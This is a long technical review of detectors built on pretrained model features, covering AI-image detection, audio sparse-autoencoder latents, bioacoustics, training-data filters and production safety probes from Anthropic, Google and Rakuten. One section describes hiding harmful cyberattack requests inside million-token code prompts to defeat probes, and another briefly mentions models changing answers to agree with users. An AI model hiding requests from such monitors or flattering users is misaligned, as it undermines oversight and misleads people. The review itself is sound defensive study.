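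JPEG compression and resizing mainly remove fine detail, so they should interfere less with a detector that relies on coarser patterns. In Cozzolino and colleagues' tests, the largest DINOv3 model remained fairly stable under resizing and under JPEG compression down to a quality of 55 out of 100. Strong blur and noise made it miss many more generated images, but it still raised few false alarms.

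Detectors built on older models are less robust to image degradation. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a detector based on DINOv2 fell from 86.2% on clean images to 64.0% on degraded ones, and that JPEG compression was the hardest case. Training on matched clean and degraded copies raised accuracy on degraded images to 73.1%.

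Compression is still a problem for specialised detectors of images from current generators. In *DailyBench* (2026), JPEG compression at a quality of 50 left a detector called FPD with 82% accuracy on images from FLUX.2 and 74% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Sharing images in practice does more damage than compressing them once in a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues tested DINOv3 on images that had passed through social media and on images recaptured from a screen or print.

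| Images | Real images recognised | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 95.1% | 93.0% |
| After social media | 98.0% | 71.2% |
| Recaptured from a screen or print | 96.4% | 64.7% |

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images from social media, of which 500 are generated. At the rates in the table, the detector would find 356 of the generated images, miss 144, and flag 190 real photographs, so about a third of the flagged images would be real. The results could help journalists decide what to investigate, but an unflagged image might still be generated.

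The method also performs poorly when only part of an image is fake. DINOv3 detected 45% to 61% of photographs in which a generator had replaced one region. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to pooling, because one score for the whole image mixes a small edited region with a large real one. Effort, a specialised detector, detected 77% to 80% of these images. A classifier that scores each patch separately might also do better, but it would need training images with the edited regions marked.

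Whether a miss counts as a failure can depend on what the user wants to detect. Many generators include a component that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Zhou and colleagues passed otherwise unaltered real photographs through this component, and DINOv3 flagged at most 8% of the results, which they call a limitation. Cozzolino and colleagues ran a similar test and treated the low flag rate as a strength, since the content of the photographs was still real. A forensic examiner might want to know about such processing, while a newsroom would probably want the detector to ignore it.

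## Detecting speech, sounds and music

Audio models divide a recording into frames that are much shorter than most of the sounds people want to detect. Two widely used speech models are Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and HuBERT, a Meta model trained to predict masked parts of recordings. Each layer of these models computes 50 activations per second, one per 20-millisecond frame, so a one-second laugh covers 50 frames. A single word can show what a text latent responds to, but 20 milliseconds of sound is too short to recognise. To name an audio latent, people have to listen to longer clips or compare its activations with labelled events.

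One frame can also contain overlapping sounds, such as a voice, traffic and a song, so a detector needs a separate yes-or-no output for each sound. Overlap makes latents harder to name too. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) sorted latents by whether speech, music or other sounds activate them most often. In most layers, nearly all the latents for other sounds also counted as latents for music.

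### Latents for laughter and whispering

Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on every encoder layer of a small Whisper model and the base HuBERT model, using about 2,800 hours of audio. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, with an average of 50 active per frame. To find detectors, the researchers compared latents with the labels of 1,000 clips. They tried many thresholds for each latent and kept the latents that reached an F1 above 0.5.

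| Sound | Layers with a matching latent |
|---|---|
| Whispering | HuBERT 1 to 5 |
| Laughter | HuBERT 1 to 6; Whisper 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezes | 1 to 7 in both models |
| Breathing, animal sounds | None reliable |

A latent in HuBERT's layer 4 detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6. Its F1 could be lower on new recordings, because the search tried thousands of latents and many thresholds and picked the best combination.

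The evidence for environmental noise is mostly automated descriptions of latents, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", without scores for how well the latents detect these sounds. The label search found no reliable latent for animal sounds, so the "birds chirping" latent may not be a good bird detector.

The researchers also report that over half of the latents are stable when training starts from a different random point. They counted a latent as stable if some latent in the other run fired on mostly the same frames (an intersection over union above 0.5). They give these figures only for HuBERT:

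| HuBERT layer | Speech | Sound events | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

The share of latents that recur across training runs exceeds 50% only in late layers, and never on sound events. The latents for whispering and laughter are mostly in earlier layers, where few latents recur, so a retrained dictionary may lack them. The same is true of dictionaries for language models. A latent can also recur in every run and still be a poor detector.

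### Erasing a vowel and reducing false speech detections

According to *AudioSAE*, erasing a concept requires removing 19% to 27% of the latents. This range comes from a test on spoken vowels, using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. The researchers removed HuBERT's latents one by one, starting with those that best distinguished "A", and retrained a classifier after each removal. Once they had removed 19% of the latents (1,152), the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until they had removed more than 27%.

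Detection needs far fewer latents than erasure. When the researchers added latents instead of removing them, one or two were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. Single entries in HuBERT's raw activations were also enough, so the SAE wasn't necessary for this. Broader properties needed more latents. About 10 to 150 captured most of the information about a speaker's gender or the presence of background noise, while accent or emotion took 500 to 3,000. A single latent is therefore unlikely to detect a Scottish accent.

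The study's best-known result, a 70% cut in false speech detections, measures how well the researchers could control Whisper's behaviour. They trained a classifier to predict when Whisper would mistake other sounds for speech, then shifted the 100 most influential latents in the opposite direction while the model ran. The average rate of false speech detections on three datasets fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Shifting the latents three times as far almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

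The classifier's own scores are more relevant to detection. With 100 latents, its F1 was between 0.67 and 0.82, depending on the dataset. With one latent, it was 0.33 and 0.35 on two datasets and 0.70 on the third. The 0.70 is only slightly better than flagging every recording, which would score about 0.68 because Whisper made this mistake on about half of that dataset.

### Detecting Whisper's invented transcriptions

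Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. One likely cause is that its internet training data paired some silence, noise and music with unrelated text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the encoder's activations can be used to predict these errors. The researchers trained logistic regressions on raw activations and on SAE latents, using three collections of noise and sound events. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over all encoder layers, for a small and a large Whisper model.

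| Test recordings | Small, raw | Small, latents | Large, raw | Large, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sounds | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Background noise | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sound events | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| All combined | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Scores were higher in later layers, so a user who picked the best layer would do better than these averages. Using 50 to 100 latents worked about as well as using all of them.

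Latents seem to have an advantage over raw activations in the large model, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers averaged raw activations over all frames and each latent only over the frames where it fired. The published raw scores for the large model are also identical on every test for two different training sets, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

The labels are another weakness. The researchers counted a transcription as invented if Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below 0.6 or its average confidence in the text was above a cut-off. The classifier therefore predicts whether a recording would get past Whisper's filter, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether the text is invented. Some of the sound-event recordings also contain real speech. On a version of the recordings without speech, music or other human sounds, the large model's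 scores fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for raw activations and 0.71 for latents.

Detectors trained on one kind of noise could fail on another. With the small model, classifiers trained on one noise collection did no better than guessing on the background-noise recordings (0.46 with raw activations and 0.49 with latents). Training on all three collections raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.73.

The small model invented text for 73% of the test recordings and the large model for 87%, by the researchers' definition. With rates this high, checking whether a recording contains speech before transcribing it may be simpler. Aparin and colleagues mention screening audio with a separate model, but they don't compare their classifiers with it.

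### Pitch, loudness and timbre

Many music generators work with compressed codes instead of raw sound, using an audio autoencoder to produce the codes and turn them back into sound. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the codes of several audio autoencoders, then trained linear probes to predict acoustic properties from the latents. They measured timbre by whether a sound's energy lies mostly at high or low frequencies.

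| Property | Number of levels | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75% to 87% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 56% to 63% |
| Loudness, other autoencoders | 20 | 17% to 49% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17% to 46% |

Pitch was by far the easiest to predict, even though it had the most levels. The low scores for loudness and timbre may partly reflect near misses, since predicting level 8 instead of 9 counts as an error.

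These results come from probes that combine all the latents, so they don't show that a single latent detects a particular note. Paek and colleagues also didn't test probes on the original codes, so it's unclear whether the SAE helped. Anyone who only wants to measure pitch or loudness can use the ordinary audio software that they used to label the training data. The latents are more useful for controlling generated music, for example by raising its pitch while leaving the loudness largely unchanged.

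### Musical concepts and chords

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) looked for broader concepts in MusicGen, Meta's music generator. They trained SAEs on five layers of a small and a large version, then removed latents that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of tracks. This left 4,697 latents, half of them from a single SAE for an early layer of the large model. The number of distinct concepts is smaller because different SAEs sometimes contained the same one, such as distorted rock.

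Some of the latents match familiar categories, such as taiko drums and baroque harpsichord, while others respond to patterns with no standard name, such as a single sustained note on any instrument. This makes them useful for discovery, but Singh and colleagues didn't measure their precision or recall as detectors. The 25% limit could also remove latents for very common sounds, such as singing, that a user might want to detect.

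Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, found a way to name musical latents in groups. Moving a C major chord up one semitone makes it C♯ major, and after 12 steps it is C major again. They made copies of each recording one and two semitones higher and trained a separate SAE on each version, forcing all three to use the same latent numbers for the same moment in the recording. Latent 40 in the second SAE should then represent the same kind of chord as latent 40 in the first, one semitone higher. Matching directions between the SAEs links the latents of one dictionary into a ring of 12, so naming one latent in the ring also names the other 11.

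The rings for major and minor chords work fairly well as detectors. The table gives the percentage of the music in three collections, by duration, for which each method identified the right chord. The ring and the probe both use activations from MuQ, a pretrained music model, and both were given the times at which each chord begins and ends.

| Method | POP909 | RWC | Slakh2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
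| Ring of latents | 79.0 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Trained probe | 81.5 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| LVCR, a specialised chord recogniser | 81.4 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

When the method had to estimate the chord boundaries from the latents, the ring's scores fell to between 73.7% and 77.4%. A different ring tracked the key of a piece and was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a probe on whole songs. Lin and Xia didn't find this ring in MusicFM, the other model they tested.

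### Why automated descriptions are weaker for sound

People can't listen to clips for every latent. Singh and colleagues estimate that playing ten 10-second clips for each of 655 latents would take about 18 hours, not counting time to think about the answers. Language models can describe text latents automatically because they are already good at summarising text, but Paek and colleagues argue that audio models can't yet describe sounds as reliably.

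The first difficulty in labelling a latent is choosing which audio to play. *AudioSAE* joins the frames on which a latent fires into two-second pieces, describes them with a captioning model and summarises the captions with GPT-4o mini. The captioning model was trained mostly on music and other sounds, so it missed details of speech, describing a latent for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". Taking frames out of context also causes errors, because many people saying the same vowel can sound like a conversation.

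Whole clips keep the context but may include other sounds. *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) chooses clips in which a latent is active both strongly and for much of the time, by multiplying its mean activation by the share of frames in which it fires. Suppose a latent has a value of 10 in one of ten frames of clip A, and 1 in eight of ten frames of clip B. Clip A has the higher mean (1.0 against 0.8), but it scores only 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, while clip B scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This rule favours steady sounds, so it may choose poor examples for a latent that responds to brief sounds such as sneezes.

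Faisal and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They compared the names of its latents with the labels in a collection of sound events. The F1 score was 0.60 with their rule, 0.42 with mean activation alone and 0.45 with the share of active frames alone. Experts also listened to the clips that best represented each latent and rated 50 of the names, giving them an average of 4.29 out of 5. Neither test checked whether a latent stays inactive when its named sound is absent, and both are less strict than the detection tests for text latents.

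Conventional classifiers sometimes supply better names for latents than a language model does. Singh and colleagues asked 80 people to choose the best label for three clips and rate their confidence. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for labels from Essentia, a library of audio classifiers, and 3.19 for labels from Google's Gemini. But if Essentia already has a good label for a sound, a user can run Essentia on the recordings instead of using the latent.

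### Detecting animals from a few examples

Researchers in bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds, mostly avoid the naming problem by training a small classifier on a frozen model's embeddings, using a few labelled examples of the animal they want to find. *Distilling Spectrograms into Tokens* (2025) describes two models used this way, BirdNET and Google's Perch, as standard tools in real deployments. *Perch 2.0* (2025) points out that researchers can compute the embeddings of a large collection once and reuse them for every new search or classifier.

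A frozen model's features can help detect an animal that wasn't in its training data. *Circadian rhythms and the use of transfer learning* describes a detector for the crested argus, a critically endangered bird in Vietnam. BirdNET's training data covered more than 6,000 species but not this one, so the researchers trained a classifier on BirdNET's embeddings. They took training and test recordings from different days, which makes the test more realistic, but the test recordings contained only 22 calls, so each missed call lowers recall by about 4.5 percentage points.

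Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) tested how well Perch 2.0's features work on underwater recordings in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*. The model was trained on recordings of more than 14,500 species, mostly birds, but only about a dozen of the recordings were of whales and their relatives, and most of those were made above water. The researchers trained logistic regressions on 16 examples per class and tested them on the remaining recordings. The table gives the average AUROC over five random choices of training examples.

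| Task | Perch 2.0 | BirdNET | Google's whale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback or killer whale | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.954 |
| Five killer whale populations | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.821 |
| Reef sounds | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.855 |

With only 8 examples per class, Perch 2.0 still scored 0.983 on the first task and 0.917 on the second. Google's whale model has a built-in classifier that needs no new examples, but it scored only 0.612 on the whale recordings. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may have adapted too closely to the microphones in its training data. A new classifier trained on the same model's embeddings scored 0.954, so the embeddings did contain the necessary information.

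These scores are probably somewhat optimistic for field use, because the same tasks were used in choosing the final version of Perch 2.0. The whale clips were also short sections that people had already found and labelled, whereas a monitoring programme has to search long recordings that may contain hardly any whales.

In a competition described in *BioDCASE*, McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026) gave participants Perch 2.0 embeddings of five-second windows from three bird collections and one whale collection. Participants competed to choose the most informative windows to label, up to 500 per collection. A small neural network gave a separate score for each species or call type, so it could report several in the same window. This was necessary because windows in one bird collection contained an average of 2.83 species.

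The competition used average precision, which is 1 if every window containing a species ranks above every window without it. Unlike AUROC, it is usually low for rare species. Averaged over the whole labelling process, the score was 0.401 when windows were chosen at random and 0.507 with the best selection method. In one bird collection, the best method raised the score from 0.374 to 0.625. Choosing which windows to label can therefore matter a great deal, but 500 labels were far from enough for perfect detection. Detection at a new site would also be harder than in this test, because windows from the same bird recording could appear in both training and testing.

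It is still unclear what these embeddings contain. *Beyond task performance* (Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict 88 acoustic measurements from the embeddings of several bioacoustic models. Loudness was the easiest to recover (the probes explained 76% of its variance), and fundamental frequency, which determines pitch, was the hardest (33%). In the study of audio autoencoders, by contrast, pitch was the easiest to recover. No single bioacoustic model captured all the measurements well, and combining the embeddings of several models worked best.

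Specialised models can still outperform general embeddings that don't capture the features that matter for a group of animals. *Decoding Insect Song* (2026) compares Perch 2.0 with PULSE, a model built for grasshoppers, crickets and their relatives. PULSE did better both with and without labelled recordings from a new site.

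## What working pipelines use, and why

Working pipelines usually use a separate small classifier that reads the text, image or recording directly. A text classifier can run on CPUs, and it keeps working when a team switches to another language model. Anyone with labelled examples can test the classifier without access to a model's activations. A reused feature would have to be clearly more accurate to outweigh these advantages, but for language identification it was slightly less accurate than fastText.

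### Filtering web text for training

Developers of language models filter enormous collections of web pages before training, so even a little computation per page adds up. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes how one team prepared web text for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The team blocked known malicious sites, kept pages that fastText confidently labelled as English or Chinese, and removed prohibited content with a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It used larger models, fine-tuned from Qwen, to remove advertisements and menus and to judge qualities such as factual accuracy. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting English pages with GlotLID and using pycld2, another conventional tool, as a fallback.

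A large model can also supply the labels for a small one. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, used a language model to score pages for quality and trained fastText to imitate the scores. Running fastText over the web crawl took far less compute than running the larger model would have. The pipeline masked personal data with rules, such as checking whether the digits of a national ID or credit card number satisfy the official checksum. Rules like these need no training data, and their mistakes are easy to explain.

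*GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset built with two fastText quality classifiers. Its developers chose fastText, a small model, partly for its speed and partly because of an earlier finding that, with carefully chosen training examples, it could select better training data than a method that asks a language model whether each page is helpful.

### Quality filters built on frozen embeddings

Some data filters reuse the features of a pretrained model. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu classifier scores web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its developers had Llama 3 70B score 450,000 pages, then trained a small classification head to predict those scores from the embeddings of a frozen model, Snowflake-arctic-embed. They used the classifier to build FineWeb-Edu, an English training dataset. NVIDIA includes it as a step in NeMo Curator, its software for preparing training data.

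This is close to a probe on the embedding model's output. Training the head was enough to pick out the information relevant to educational value, so nobody had to find or name a feature for it.

In the Hugging Face thread *Choice on pretrained model and fine-tuning*, Avditvs asked the developers why they had frozen the embedding model. One of them replied that Llama's scores were often off by a point, and that freezing the model helped keep the classifier from overfitting to these errors. A smaller version of the embedding model worked as well as a larger one.

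Hugging Face reports an F1 of 82% for the classifier at a threshold of 3, but the published counts for about 47,000 test pages give an F1 of only 68% on the pages it is meant to find. Llama gave only 9% of the test pages a score of 3 or more. The classifier found 62% of these, and 76% of the pages it selected were correct. The 82% seems to be an average of the 68% and the much higher F1 for the other pages.

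Almost all the pages it missed received a 2, so they were close to the threshold. Such errors matter less in a training filter, which only has to improve the collection on average, but they would be a problem in moderation, where each decision affects someone.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, compared fastText with a small neural network on frozen embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model. They trained language models on the pages each method selected in five languages, then ranked the models on a range of benchmarks. The average rank (lower is better) was 4.35 for the network on embeddings, 7.17 for fastText and 8.72 for data without a quality classifier.

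The network's advantage required embeddings that took about 4,000 hours on H100 GPUs to compute for 20 languages, whereas training either kind of classifier took a few minutes on a CPU. Messmer and colleagues still consider fastText a promising choice for teams with less compute. But they published the embeddings, so someone who wants to filter the same pages for another property can train a new classifier without running XLM-RoBERTa again. They left the model frozen to allow this kind of reuse.

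Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more than 100 languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated about 5 million pages into English and scored the translations with existing English filters, including FineWeb-Edu's. They then trained a small network to predict these scores from frozen embeddings of the original pages. Even a network trained only on English selected better multilingual training data than simple rules did, so the embeddings seem to represent quality similarly across languages.

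### When the large model is already running

Resource requirements are different in moderation because a large model is already reading every message. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a standard setup in which a separate guard model screens each prompt before the main model answers. With Llama 3.2 3B as the main model, total peak memory was 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a guard model, depending on which of three guards was used, and 6.5 to 7.0 GB with probes on the main model instead. Two of the guards were more than twice as large as the main model, so the saving would be proportionally smaller for a very large main model.

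Reading the activations takes almost no extra time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no measurable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight. These figures exclude the time to run the probe, but a linear probe adds very little.

More elaborate probes can also be fast. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and detects requests or actions that would help a cyberattack, updating a running summary of the conversation at each token. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Another language model, Kimi K3, caught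 72.7% by reading the text.

The comparison probably favours the probe, because it was trained on more than a million passages labelled by the same process as the test passages. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%, but this setup needed an extra GPU.

Connecting a probe to a live service still takes considerable engineering. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that serving software processes parts of many requests together and rearranges them at every step. The probe therefore has to keep track of which activations belong to which user, and its failures must not bring down the service.

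### Anthropic's cost comparison

Anthropic had already developed separate classifiers to detect requests for dangerous information. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the classifier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether the main model's activations could be used to detect these requests with less compute.

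The researchers trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks and prompts from people who had tried to defeat an earlier system. They compared performance at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a detector with more false alarms would be impractical.

The four separate classifiers required 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's compute. The table compares them with the detectors that reused the main model. Most of the table's compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.

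| Detector | Extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to the 25% classifier |

The mean probe did poorly because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average score of a long prompt. The moving-average probe keeps a running score, averages it with each new token's score, and uses the highest value reached. If every token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 0 except for two consecutive tokens that score 1, the running score rises to 0.5 and then 0.75, while the mean is only 0.002.

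Cunningham and colleagues also used the cheap detectors as a first stage, passing only suspicious prompts to the most expensive classifier. Since nearly all prompts are harmless, the average cost is approximately

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. With a 0.1% probe, a second stage as expensive as the main model and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's cost instead of 100%. In the experiments, two-stage detection cut the cost of classification by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. The study didn't test these detectors against people trying to evade them, which is a risk for any detector, internal or separate.

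### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Short passages in long prompts were an even bigger problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's study of requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers hid harmful requests in large amounts of ordinary code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens. They had trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The last column of the table averages over all the tests, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack.

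| Detector | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with mean pooling | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

At this threshold, the ordinary attention probe missed most of the attacks, and the false alarms on long inputs that the paper reports for attention probes don't appear. Using the highest-scoring token during training and testing reduced missed attacks to 0.4% but raised false alarms on long ordinary prompts to 7.8%.

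The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so one unusual token is less likely to trigger an alarm. It did almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's AI chips.

The researchers also paired the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. The pair made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, although these estimates are highly uncertain. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products.

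These are among the best examples of internal detectors in practical use, but they come from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, which all have a commercial interest in showing that they can monitor their models effectively at low cost. None of the three relied on a named feature.

### Rakuten's personal-data detector

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report by Goodfire and Rakuten, describes the clearest production use of SAE latents. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers trained their detectors on synthetic messages, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese.

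Rakuten runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the model that answers the customer, and the detector classifies each token using activations from a middle layer of Llama. The researchers compared several classifiers that use these activations with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned for the task.

Among the Llama-based classifiers, the one using SAE latents had the highest recall on real messages. Classifiers using raw activations dropped much more in accuracy from synthetic to real data, even when they used attention. DeBERTa matched the SAE-latent classifier when a detector had to mark exactly the right words, and did better when marking at least half of an item was enough.

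Goodfire acknowledges that the latents' advantage over raw activations is unusual. Its researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages, the use of Japanese, and a smaller dictionary than in most earlier studies. Latents did not outperform raw activations on English-only data, at least when that data resembled the training set.

The detector was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Its F1 was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find personal data. A company looking for a single detector would also have to consider DeBERTa, which is smaller and was at least as accurate on real messages.

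Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. Its argument for the second model is that a company can add more detectors to it at almost no extra cost, without affecting the existing ones. This makes sense for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but the report doesn't include a comparison of many detectors to demonstrate it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability methods, but it published DeBERTa's results, which makes the report more credible.

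### One million documents

Rare positives are as much of a problem in moderation as they were for Arabic tokens. Suppose a company uses a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate to check one million documents, 0.1% of which contain prohibited material.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited documents | 1,000 | 950 |
| Other documents | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

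Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged documents are prohibited, a precision of about 9%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the company would need to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.095%.

A second detector can help by checking the documents the first one flags. If it also had 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 903 correct detections and 100 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise to 90%, and the second detector would process only 1.1% of the documents. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because a document that only sounds dangerous may mislead both detectors.

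### Thresholds and drift

Choosing a threshold with a low enough false-alarm rate is hard without many harmless examples from the setting where the detector will run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a cautious method meant to keep the rate below 10%.

| Harmless examples used to set the threshold | False-alarm rate in testing |
|---|---|
| 23 | Too few to set a threshold |
| 69 | 2.0% |
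| 100 | 18.7% |
| 372 | 8.7% |

The table shows that a threshold can be far too strict in one setting and too loose in another. Each row comes from a different dataset, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sample size.

Setting a detector's threshold on examples from the wrong source can be worse than setting it on a small sample. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset. The false alarm rate rose to 27% on XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts. Setting the threshold on other safe XSTest prompts brought the rate back to about 5%.

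A correctly set threshold can also become outdated as users change what they write about or how they write. To notice this, a team has to keep labelling samples of recent messages, including some that the detector didn't flag. Separate classifiers need the same checks.

Data filters partly avoid the problem. For Chinese, German and French, Messmer and colleagues kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores, so only the ranking mattered. Moderation can't flag a fixed share of messages, because the share that is harmful varies from day to day.

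### When the underlying model changes

A separate classifier doesn't depend on which language model answers the user, but a detector that reads the model's internal activations may fail when that model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The table shows how often the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

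| Update | Share of cases with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Storing or computing with less precise numbers | 1% to 3% |
| Fine-tuning | 43% |
| Fine-tuning on top of a less precise model | 54% |

The risk depended on what the probe detected. Large drops in performance occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal data, but in only 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but its direction had changed. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without using labels.

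Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests, by contrast, kept working on later models, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated 17 to 35 degrees during fine-tuning. A 35-degree rotation alone would preserve 82% (the cosine of the angle) of the separation between the two groups, and the distilled models preserved 88% to 98%. However, Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the same data used for the most stable probes in Duan's study, so the good results might not carry over to personal data.

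Moving a probe to a model from a different family is harder, because the two models may not even have the same number of activations. Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and looked for a rotation that aligned their activations. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average, the rotation R minimises

Σ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖²

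The mapping R converts the old probe's direction, w, into Rw, the direction for the new model. Across six models from four families, probes transferred this way kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing on three tasks that concern the prompt itself, such as detecting whether a request is harmful. Difference-of-means probes transferred best. More flexible mappings aligned the sample sentences more closely but gave worse detectors, because they shrank directions that mattered for detection but along which the sample sentences varied little.

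The method worked less well for predicting a model's behaviour. Probes that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user had an AUROC of 0.78 when trained on that model and 0.71 when transferred. This is partly because the models often behaved differently on the same prompt, so the correct prediction for one model was wrong for another.

On the four main tasks, a transferred probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, so transfer saved only about that many labels. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining the probe whenever the original labelled texts are available, and transferring it only when privacy rules or deleted data make retraining impossible.

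*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that probes built on SAE latents also worked reasonably well when moved from the smallest Pythia model to the next size up, except on tasks involving code and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same latents fixed the problem.

Teams can avoid most of this work by keeping the model behind the detector fixed. Rakuten can replace the model that answers its customers and leave Llama unchanged, and the data filters likewise use a frozen embedding model. This requires running a second model, so teams lose the main saving of an internal detector.

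### Closed models and audits

Customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider for internal detectors, as with the Anthropic and Google probes. To run their own detector, they need a separate classifier or an open model running alongside the closed one.

Separate classifiers are also easier for outsiders to audit. To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs only the text, the classifier and its threshold. For a probe, the auditor also needs the exact version of the language model, including any fine-tuning, and must process the conversation the same way the original system did.

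Named latents could make individual decisions easier to explain, as they did in the auditable detector of machine-written text. Goodfire says the latents in Rakuten's detector are easy to interpret, but the report doesn't include the results. By contrast, Hugging Face published its quality classifier and a full count of its errors, so anyone can check how accurate it is.
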